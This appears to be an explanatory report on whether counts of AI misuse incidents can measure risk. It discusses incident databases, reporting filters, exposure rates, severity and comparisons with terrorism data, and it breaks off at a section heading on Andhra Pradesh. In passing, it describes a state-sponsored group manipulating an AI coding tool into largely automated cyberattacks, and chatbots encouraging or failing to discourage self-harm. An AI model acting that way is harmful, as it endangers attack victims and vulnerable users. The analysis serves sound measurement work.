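# Can incident counts measure the risk of AI misuse when catastrophes are rare?

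## What an incident count records and what risk means

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The term excludes accidents and harm from a system that misbehaves on its own. Most worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, because a model that can debug a program can also debug malware. Several public databases now list events in which AI caused harm, AI companies publish figures on the accounts they ban, and a few legislatures require developers to report the worst cases. These sources all produce counts, which people may read as measures of danger.

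In early 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public list that contributors build mostly from news stories, published a blog post with the line "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite this as a cautionary example in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They argue that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and what fraction of incidents are reported.

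### Incidents and near misses

A cyberattack that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a clear case of misuse. A state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool into attacking financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). The attackers automated 80–90% of the work and stepped in only at critical decision points, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

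That was clearly an incident because harm occurred and AI played a part. Many events are less clear, and the people who count incidents have not agreed on one rule for them. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, Perset and Aranda (2024) require actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. They include intentional misuse. They classify near misses, events that could have led to such harm but did not, separately as "hazards".

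The AI Incident Database lists harms and near harms together. Its definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event", and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The OECD's terms make the same event a hazard, so it would not be counted as an OECD incident. Wei and Heim (2026) also use the broader sense of "incident" in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. A third public list, AIAAIC, covers only an event that "becomes public", a condition that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes without objection. Read literally, this condition excludes any attack that stays secret.

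Legal definitions are stricter. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. If a chatbot helps a would-be poisoner but police arrest them before anyone is hurt, that is a near miss, and the definition excludes it. Rules about how far an attempt must go or how much harm it must do to be counted are called inclusion thresholds. Changing one changes the count even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

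The phrase "AI played a part" is also loose. In a worked case on cyberattacks against large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues count any use of AI by the attacker, and conclude that AI is effectively ubiquitous in sophisticated attacks on that sector. Under that definition, a count of AI-enabled attacks is effectively a count of all sophisticated attacks on the sector. Policymakers usually want a narrower measure, which Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk: the extent to which releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. An incident count does not separate attacks that AI made possible from attacks that would have happened anyway.

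### Three factors behind one number

Suppose the definitions are fixed. A count still mixes three things. One is exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur: miles driven, conversations held, people online. It can move fast. ChatGPT went from 200 million weekly users to 700 million in about a year, by Bengio and colleagues' figures, so even if each user had stayed exactly as dangerous as before, one would expect roughly three and a half times as much harm. The other two are the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and the share of those events that end up in the tally. Multiplied together, they give the count:

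recorded count = exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × share recorded

The equation is true by definition, provided that each recorded event is real and appears once. But it relates one known number to three that are mostly unknown. The table shows the consequences, and all of its figures are invented.

| What happened | Conversations | Harmful events per million | Real events | Share recorded | Tally |
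|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Reporting improved | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Use doubled | 200 million | 10 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Conversations became twice as harmful | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Use quadrupled, conversations became half as harmful | 400 million | 5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

The tally doubles from 100 to 200 in every row after the starting year. In the row where reporting improved, the number of real events stayed at 1,000, and only the share recorded changed, rising from 10% to 20%. In the bottom row, the tally doubled even though the technology became safer per conversation.

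Something close to the bottom row has happened with driverless cars in the United States, where operators must report certain crashes to a federal regulator. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from company announcements, but only a large error would reverse the result.

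Driverless cars also offer a rare chance to estimate what share of incidents a database records, because California requires its own collision reports. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's news-based entries from 2019 to early 2025. The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions. A low share would be tolerable if the two series rose and fell together, but their correlation was only 0.123, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a statistically significant match. Some of the mismatch is presumably because the news-based entries are not limited to California. Even so, reporters follow driverless cars closely and the accidents happen on public roads, so it seems unlikely that news coverage captures fraud or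 hacking any better.

The share of incidents that gets recorded changes with public attention and detection effort. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, notes that public attention to AI brings in more reports, but that each event attracts less coverage as the systems become routine. A company that invests more in detection will find more misuse, and its criteria may change from one period to the next. Slow harms are hardly recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents, notes that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report.

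An analyst can measure a trend in incidents without knowing what share of them gets recorded, as long as that share stays constant. If it was the same in both years, it cancels when this year's count is divided by last year's. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that comparisons over time are more robust than absolute totals. A constant share is a strong assumption, though, for a subject that has been in the news as much as AI.

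### Why severity matters

An incident count treats every event as one, whether it cost somebody forty dollars or shut down a hospital. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the OECD paper and the *International AI Safety Report* define it in much the same way. Severity is the size of the harm, usually measured in deaths or money. Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area.

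To turn this into a number, take each size of event, multiply how often it happens in a year by the harm it does, and add up the results:

expected harm per year = sum over event sizes of (events per year × harm per event)

Suppose that in one year there are 1,000 small frauds costing $10,000 each and a 1% chance of an attack costing $10 billion. Expected harm is $10 million from the frauds plus $100 million from the attack, or $110 million. The next year, the frauds fall to 500 and the chance of the attack rises to 2%. The incident count would very probably halve, because the attack is unlikely to happen in either year, but expected harm would rise to $205 million.

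Milder versions of this problem appear in ordinary data. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures showing that investment fraud complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. Complaints grew by about half and losses by about a third, so using the count to measure harm would have overstated the growth in harm.

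### Three questions for a count

People use incident counts to try to answer at least three questions: whether a common harm is growing, how much harm there is in total, and how likely a catastrophe is. Each question requires different evidence, and much confusion comes from answering one with data suited to another.

The easiest question to answer with incident counts is whether a frequent harm is growing, because the share of incidents recorded only has to stay constant. But "growing" can mean more victims, which is what a fraud squad cares about, or more victims per unit of exposure, which is what someone needs to know to judge whether the models have become more dangerous. Exposure to misuse is very hard to measure. Car mileage is recorded, but attackers, as Mengesha and colleagues put it, "declare nothing", and failed attacks go unreported. For investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-made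 video, images or voices of real people), the right denominator would be every attempt to lure someone, including those that failed, but nobody has that figure. The number of American adults who use the internet is known, at about 249 million, but it has been flat since 2023, so dividing by it leaves the trend unchanged. The team examined the scams and the attacks on financial firms and classed both as "unclassifiable", which seems right.

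To estimate total harm, the analyst needs to know what share of incidents is recorded, as well as whether that share is stable, and the estimate is very sensitive to it. Surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private American complaints service). Mengesha and colleagues therefore multiply by about twenty, which turns some 42,000 complaints in 2024 about one kind of cryptocurrency scam into roughly 850,000 victims. However, the surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and cover all sorts of consumer fraud. Someone who has lost their savings may well be more likely to complain than someone who has overpaid for diet pills. If the true share were 10%, the estimate would fall by half. Bengio and colleagues say that the harms from AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery are well documented, but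 that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

The likelihood of a catastrophe is a separate question, and the answer depends on how large an event must be to count as one. This report uses the threshold in California's law on frontier models, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law also sets conditions on what the model did. For a cyberattack, the model must have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so the intrusion of 2025, in which people made the critical decisions, would arguably have fallen outside the definition even if it had caused more than $1 billion in damage. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed,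 so this threshold will affect an official count.

The recorded count for a catastrophe that has not yet happened is zero, and correcting it for exposure or reporting does little to help estimate the risk. Any estimate also needs something else, such as an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they become larger. That assumption largely determines the estimate when harm is fat-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but common enough to account for most of the total harm. It is also far from clear that the frequent events and the feared ones belong to the same series. A doubling of romance scams would be little evidence about the chance that somebody builds a biological weapon, because the people, skills and obstacles are mostly different. The link between small and large events is more plausible for cyberattacks, since a criminal group can use similar methods on a dentist's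 office and a power company.

### The comparison with terrorism

Terrorism provides a longer record of this kind of harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, listed it among the neighbouring fields. Terrorists act on purpose and adapt to defences. They prepare in secret, so some abandoned plots leave no trace. A handful of attacks account for a large part of the deaths. Researchers built the best-known databases largely from news reports and have had decades to find out what those databases miss.

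The comparison is weakest on the attackers' tools. Bomb-makers' abilities changed slowly and differed between groups. People who misuse AI mostly share a few commercial models, so one new release can change what all of them can do within months. Bengio and colleagues report that, in the year to February 2026, AI agents went from reliably finishing programming tasks that take a human under ten minutes to finishing ones that take about half an hour. A base rate (how often a kind of event has happened per year) from before such a jump describes attackers with weaker tools. However, a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch some of the preparation as it happens, which police could seldom do with a bomb plot. It can't do this when attackers download a model and run it themselves.

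## Public tallies of AI misuse and how events get into them

Public tallies of AI misuse range from a few hundred events to more than 14,000. Much of the difference comes from how people find events and when they treat two reports as the same event.

### The main tallies

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in news articles, court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors sort these into separate incidents, or sometimes group similar events into one entry. Abraham and colleagues counted about 1,200 incidents in the database in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 around the middle of 2026.

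By mid-2026, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932, or 84%. An unknown number of anonymous people sent the rest. Most contributors read a story and pass it on, though some set up keyword alerts. The database's contents therefore depend on what a small group happens to read. In September 2026, its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, displayed five incidents. Two concerned American police officers who had used licence-plate readers to follow women, and one of those came from an October 2022 news story. A contributor who read about one such case and then looked for others would produce that pattern. A plot of incidents by entry date would show a small rise in police stalking in September 2026.

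The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead. A news service groups articles about the same event into clusters, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it can count one event twice if two articles about it appear a week apart. Criminal cases are especially likely to be counted more than once, because the arrest, trial and sentence each bring new coverage.

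The effect can be large. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These cases are not misuse, but the same software processes misuse stories.

An MIT tracker labels the events in the AI Incident Database but adds no new ones. A language model reads each entry and classifies its cause, type and severity. It has tagged about half the incidents as intentional. The largest category is malicious actors, and the vast majority of incidents in that category are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. MIT warns that reporting is voluntary and that the patterns are only indicative. Even a perfect classifier would not fix this, because it could label only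 the incidents that volunteers submitted.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tried to remove the overlap between tallies. They pooled the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, discarded OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, and had a language model judge which records described the same event. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Some duplicates probably remain, because they told the model to keep records apart when unsure. They classed 3,828 of the incidents, or 43%, as misuse. For 1,706 of these, nearly half, they could identify no organisation that had supplied or run the AI system, so nobody can tell from the records whether a frontier model was involved.

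The newest tally, *AI Hacking Incidents*, covers only cyberattacks, broadly defined to include deepfake fraud. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, announced it in November 2026. As of 17 November, it listed 289 attacks.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

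At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200 attacks, two and a half times the figure for 2025. Some of the growth is probably an artefact of how attacks are found and recorded. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) explains that Miessler built the site over "the last few weeks", and a search in late 2026 will turn up recent reports more easily than three-year-old ones. Security firms have also had three years to learn what AI-written malware looks like. A single disclosure can also add several entries at once. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are separate hacking groups that used ChatGPT, all dated to February, and they appear to come from one disclosure.

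The right-hand column is more informative. A general increase in reporting raises the number of recorded attacks of every kind, so it should leave the percentage roughly unchanged. Better record-keeping alone therefore can't easily explain a rise from none to 45%. But an attack that AI carried out is more newsworthy than one in which a person used a chatbot to polish an email, which could also raise the percentage.

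Miessler grades each of the 289 attacks by confidence that AI played a part. In the 146 confirmed attacks, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator has stated that AI was used and given evidence. Another 110 are graded strong, which means that a credible firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code, and 33 are suspected. The grades do not show that a second party checked the claim. For 201 of the attacks, or 70%, there is only one independent publisher, and Miessler knows of another 31 only through other incident databases. The remaining 57 have two or more publishers. The list includes both attacks that caused harm and failed attempts, such as one in 2024 to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive with a cloned voice.

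### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. One event that passed all six was a knife attack in the Oerlikon district of Zürich on 1 October 2024, in which a student seriously injured three five-year-old boys. The AI Incident Database added it on 16 September 2026, as a case in which the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT for planning.

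The detection filter removes events whose harm nobody notices. People notice a stabbing at once, but a company may never discover that an intruder copied its files.

Attribution was much less certain. Nothing about a knife attack points to a chatbot. The link became public through the indictment, and if investigators had not looked into how the attacker prepared, every record would presumably have listed the case as an ordinary stabbing. Misuse is particularly likely to go unattributed to AI, because a criminal who gets help from a chatbot has good reason to hide it, and the result often looks the same as unaided work.

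Recording requires that someone write down the AI's role and that the record survive. In this case prosecutors did so. To pass the disclosure filter, the record must then reach someone who will report it. The Swiss news outlet *20 Minuten* described the indictment just before the trial. Many records never get that far. Authorities may withhold details of terrorism cases for national security reasons, and AI companies choose which blocked misuse cases to publish. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

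Whether an event is recorded also depends on how the database collects reports. The Zürich case has an entry only because a volunteer submitted the German-language *20 Minuten* article. The last filter is the database's scope. The AI Incident Database requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in the harm, so the case qualifies even though nobody has shown that ChatGPT made the attack more likely or worse. A tally restricted to attacks that AI made possible would probably leave it out.

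This attack took 715 days to enter the public tallies. Until September 2026, any count of AI-assisted attacks in 2024 was one short, and nobody could have known it. Long delays are common. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date when harm began with the date under which a database lists the incident, for cases where both were known. The median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of the cases it was 485 days or more. A tally is therefore likely to undercount incidents in its most recent year.

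Losses at the six filters compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each one passes 70% of the events that reach it. About 12% of events (0.7 to the sixth power) then end up in the database. A slight improvement at every filter, to 80%, raises that share to 26% and more than doubles the tally.

The filters also favour some harms over others. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to catch sudden, dramatic events that obviously involve AI and have English-speaking victims who complain in public. Even then, it catches few. In 2025, the FBI's internet crime centre received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. The AI Incident Database had 21 entries for deepfake investment scams in the United States that year, about 200 times fewer, though the categories are not identical. Some of those entries describe a single victim and others a whole criminal operation. The team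 used software to estimate how many people had lost money, and the estimates ranged from 23 to 970,166.

### Dividing harm by exposure

One repair is to stop counting incidents and estimate a rate. Mengesha and colleagues ask the analyst to begin with a narrow question that fixes who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm (H) and total exposure (E) for two periods and compares their growth:

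change in harm per unit of exposure = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

A negative result means that harm grew more slowly than use. The signs of the two trends determine the label.

| | Harm per unit of exposure falling | Harm per unit of exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

The analyst can also abstain, which the rules call for if the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100 or if experts cannot agree on a range. For less extreme doubt, the analyst uses an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. A computer draws thousands of combinations of values from these ranges and records how often each label comes up. The weight on "unclassifiable" grows when a trend is nearly flat or its direction varies from draw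 to draw.

The team's main worked example is the chatbot self-harm question. They estimate that American users had 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in roughly 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. The method gives a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

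Those estimates rest on a long chain of assumptions. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied that figure to every chatbot and to every month back to January 2024. The incident databases contributed almost nothing, so the correction mostly works by replacing the tally with better data. The databases only set a minimum, since true harm cannot be lower than recorded harm, and a minimum of a few cases, or even the 110,000 at the top of one range, does not change an estimate of 4 million.

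Better data on misuse rarely exist. In the worked case on large financial firms, the best source was a yearly dataset of security breaches compiled by the telecoms company Verizon. It had 117 breaches at large firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall at large firms reflects noise and a change in which organisations sent Verizon their data. They could not determine even the direction of the trend, so they abstained.

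Abstaining is better than inventing a trend, but it means the method gives no result for much of the misuse that policymakers worry about. When it does give a result, it assumes that a constant share of incidents is recorded and that risk builds up passively as people use a system. The second assumption can fail because attackers choose when to act and change their methods, so one group's new idea can cause a jump in harm per conversation. Like a raw count, the method also ignores severity.

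### Correcting for delay and attention

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had to act on late and patchy case counts, so they judged which phase an outbreak was in. Abraham and colleagues adapt this approach from disease surveillance and propose six phases for a type of AI incident, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

The model makes three corrections before it assigns a phase. It first adjusts for reporting delay, which is called nowcasting. If only half of a month's incidents usually reach the database within 30 days, nowcasting doubles the latest month's count. It then divides the count by a measure of exposure. Finally, it estimates how much of the rise and fall in incident counts follows public attention, measured by Google searches, and removes that portion.

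The team applied this method to 296 deepfake incidents recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so they estimated exposure from GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software projects. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every two years. Raw counts surged in 2023, but the corrected series had already shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

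Each correction depends on an assumption that could fail. Nowcasting assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, and the deepfake model looks back only four months, so it would have missed a case that took as long to appear as the Zürich attack. Using GitHub stars assumes that they rise with actual use, but someone who makes a deepfake with a commercial phone app never touches GitHub. The attention correction assumes that searches for "deepfake" reflect publicity rather than harm. But a real wave of deepfake fraud would also increase those searches, and the model would then subtract part of the increase it is meant to detect.

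The final label also depends on judgement. The full six-phase rules labelled deepfakes after March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues changed "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level.

They also tested the phases on driverless cars, again comparing the AI Incident Database with California's collision reports. The phases assigned from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Judging by the database, no incident occurred in 54% of months, but the official record had at least one collision in every month. The team concludes that the model cannot determine phases by itself and that a panel of experts should decide, using the model as one input.

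That result should also lower confidence in the deepfake finding. The team shows that the March 2022 shift still appears under many different model settings, but all the versions use the same news-based counts, so errors in those counts could make every version wrong.

### The CyberTipline and a misleading tick-box

Compulsory reporting makes a count less dependent on news, but a change in what companies report can distort it even more. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American companies must report any suspected child sexual abuse material they find. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

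Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the reports in 2025. That leaves about 400,000, which matches a figure in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). The article credits the number to Childlight, a child-safety institute that calculated a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023, but NCMEC's own breakdown is more useful.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
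|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| Material that other companies found in AI training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a written prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users who applied AI to an abuse file without a written prompt | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
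| AI involved in some way that the report did not explain | over 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces how Amazon's reports of child sexual abuse material were mistaken for evidence of AI misuse. The reporting form of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) had one box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The *New York Times* ran a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding the internet", and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Six months later, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The company had been scanning its AI training data for matches to known abuse images, and many of the matches were false because it had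 set the scanner to catch too much rather than too little.

The effect of scanning is fairly clear in the rise from 67,000 to 1.5 million. Amazon's AI division filed about 31,000 reports of all kinds in 2024, so its increase of nearly 1.1 million makes up about three-quarters of the total increase. The other comparison, from 4,700 to more than 400,000, excludes Amazon. NCMEC attributes only 12,000 of those reports to training data, and its figures do not show how much of the remaining rise came from companies searching more thoroughly.

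Changes in detection and reporting may explain much of the increase. NCMEC added an option to flag files as AI-generated only in October 2023, so it was available for less than three months of the baseline year. Companies other than Amazon sent about 105,000 AI-linked reports in the first half of 2025, and the categories in the table imply at least 225,000 more in the second half. A large company switching on a new detector could have caused this jump, but so could a popular new image tool. New reporting rules can also cause increases this large. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the rise in company reports of child sex trafficking, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, directly to a law that made reporting compulsory.

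Other evidence suggests that companies miss much of the AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, they flagged about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives the most defensible figure for misuse, more than 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material. NCMEC gives no matching figure for 2023, so nobody can calculate a growth rate.

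### What former members of Boko Haram described

Interviews can reveal misuse that leaves no public record. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and its offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published the study on 10 July 2026.

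Juelich found that both factions used commercial chatbots in many parts of their military work, from planning to reviewing completed missions. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* notes that earlier accounts of terrorists' use of AI were mostly about propaganda and recruitment. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich describes dedicated units and organised training in using the tools, and calls adoption "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought".

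The interviewees were not a random sample. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade and still needed a great deal of trust-building to find people who would talk, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Those who have left an armed group may differ from those who stayed. Interviewees may also misremember, exaggerate or play down their own part. Twenty-seven accounts can establish that a practice existed, especially where people from rival factions agree, but they cannot show what fraction of attacks involved AI or whether those attacks would have failed without it.

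The timing of the interviews is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The difference matters because the chatbots of 2023 were far weaker than those of 2026.

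It is unclear whether any of this use had reached a public tally before Juelich published, but given the six filters, probably little of it had. Miessler's list covers cyberattacks, and this use was mostly for other things. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor depend largely on news. A raid in rural Nigeria may not be reported at all, and a reporter who does cover it has no way of knowing what the attackers had asked a chatbot beforehand. The raid might well appear in a terrorism database, but with no link to AI, and these databases also have gaps where there is little press coverage.

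Publication of the study could then inflate the count. Press coverage ran from July into August, long enough for the OECD monitor, which uses a four-day window, to split it into several entries. These would all be dated summer 2026, regardless of when the fighters used the chatbots.

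## Terrorism databases checked against police records

An incident count can measure a trend only if the share of events recorded stays constant, and nobody has a complete record of AI misuse to test this against. Terrorism researchers had a more complete record in one Indian state, where the police kept their own list of attacks by Maoist rebels. They compared it with three databases built from news reports. The databases included between 2% and 32% of the attacks, and those shares varied widely from year to year.

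### How the Global Terrorism Database is compiled

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) lists attacks by non-state groups around the world since 1970, including some that failed. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles it entirely from public material such as news archives, books, legal documents and older datasets.

The database began as a commercial product. LaFree and Dugan, in *Introducing the Global Terrorism Database*, describe how the Pinkerton security company recorded attacks from 1970 to 1997 to advise corporate clients on risk. Clients would rather hear about too many attacks than too few, so Pinkerton's staff included threats, property damage and borderline criminal cases. They recorded 67,179 incidents, nearly 53% of which were attacks on property that hurt nobody. The list that academics used most at the time covered only international attacks and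 had about 10,800 incidents. But Pinkerton's staff could record only what reached the sources they read, and they listed a single incident in North Korea in the whole period.

Four organisations have collected the data since 1970, and they did not work in the same way.

| Date of attack | Who collected the data | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1997 | Pinkerton | As events happened |
| 1998–March 2008 | Center for Terrorism and Intelligence Studies | Mostly years later, from archives |
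| April 2008–October 2011 | Institute for the Study of Violent Groups | Close to real time |
| From November 2011 | START | Close to real time, with many more sources from 2012 |

Researchers collected data on the attacks of 1998 to 2007 retrospectively, after some news sources had disappeared, so those years are probably less complete. START's *Data Collection Methodology* warns that differences in the number of attacks before and after 1 January 1998, 1 April 2008 and 1 January 2012 come partly from changes in collection, and advises researchers to adjust for this. The data for 1993 are missing because Pinkerton lost the index cards in an office move. Attacks in the original data peaked at 5,325 in 1992, so a graph that plotted 1993 as zero would wrongly show terrorism stopping for a year just after its peak.

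START made the 2012 change on purpose, when it took over the work from outside contractors. Previously, each year of attacks had been compiled from about 300 news sources. For 2012, START used more than 1,500, including English translations of local papers. By late 2013 its software was downloading about 1.3 million articles a day. A keyword search cut these to about 7,000, and removing articles with nearly identical wording left about 2,500. A machine-learning model then selected about 550 for people to read.

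The number of recorded attacks jumped soon after the new system started. START's staff wrote that a direct comparison of 2011 with 2012 "likely overstates the increase". Part of the rise was surely real. Recorded attacks in Nigeria rose from 173 to 597, and Boko Haram, which was growing fast, carried out well over half of the additional ones. But a team that reads more local newspapers will also find more attacks there, and the totals alone don't show how much of the rise came from more attacks and how much from better coverage.

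### The dispute over suicide attacks

Good Authority's *Government data exaggerate the increase in terrorist attacks* (2014), by Robert Pape, Keven Ruby and Vincent Bauer, began a four-part public exchange about this problem on a political science site. The three kept a separate database of suicide attacks at the University of Chicago. News outlets were using the GTD to report that terrorism had reached a record high. Pape's team argued that START had widened its sources without recollecting the earlier years in the same way, so it was bound to find more attacks after 2011. They gave the figures in a later post, Good Authority's *How to fix the flaws in the Global Terrorism Database*.

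| Suicide attacks recorded | 2007 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | 359 | 619 | +72% |
| Chicago database | 521 | 423 | −19% |

START's staff replied on the website Good Authority that the two series were remarkably similar, with a correlation of 0.88 from 1983 to 2013 and 0.94 from 2003 to 2011. They also pointed out that the inclusion rules differed. The Chicago team counted only attacks in which the attacker died and required two sources for each. START required one source and included attackers who were stopped before they could detonate a bomb. When START's staff made the rules more alike, the gap between the counts narrowed, especially in 2012 and 2013.

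The point about rules is fair, but the correlations are weak evidence. The higher one covers data only up to 2011, just before the change that Pape's team complained about. And because a correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, it can stay high over thirty years even if one database starts finding far more attacks in the last two. The ratio between the databases is more informative. The GTD had about 0.7 suicide attacks for each one in the Chicago database in 2007 and about 1.5 in 2013. The rules could explain that by themselves only if foiled attacks and others counted by START alone had multiplied within six years.

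Pape's team proposed that START publish the data as four separate files, mark the breaks on every graph, and collect one year's data by both the old and new methods to measure the difference. In its final reply, *Global terrorism data show that the reach of terrorism is expanding* (Good Authority, 2014), START said it had already tried separate files and had then spent two years merging them under common definitions. It added that nobody could reconstruct the past by the new method, because old news sources disappear. Its most recent attempt to restore the 1993 data had recovered about 15% of the cases.

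That is a good answer to the demand that START collect everything again, but a weaker one to the proposal for a single overlapping year. START could have counted how many of the 2012 attacks appeared in the 300 or so sources of the kind it used before, which would have given at least a rough correction. The people who maintain an AI incident database could do the same whenever they change their search software.

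START's better argument in the same reply was that, in both databases, the number of countries with more than ten successful suicide attacks in a year rose from three in 2007 to seven in 2013. Wider sourcing at START cannot explain a rise in the Chicago data, so the attacks were probably spreading to more countries, even if the world total had not reached a new peak.

Changes of source still make widely quoted figures hard to compare across years. The Global Terrorism Index, a think tank's ranking, used to rely on the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). According to 9DASHLINE's *When think-tanks get terrorism wrong*, it now relies on a commercial database that outsiders cannot inspect.

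### Andhra Pradesh, 2005 to 2009

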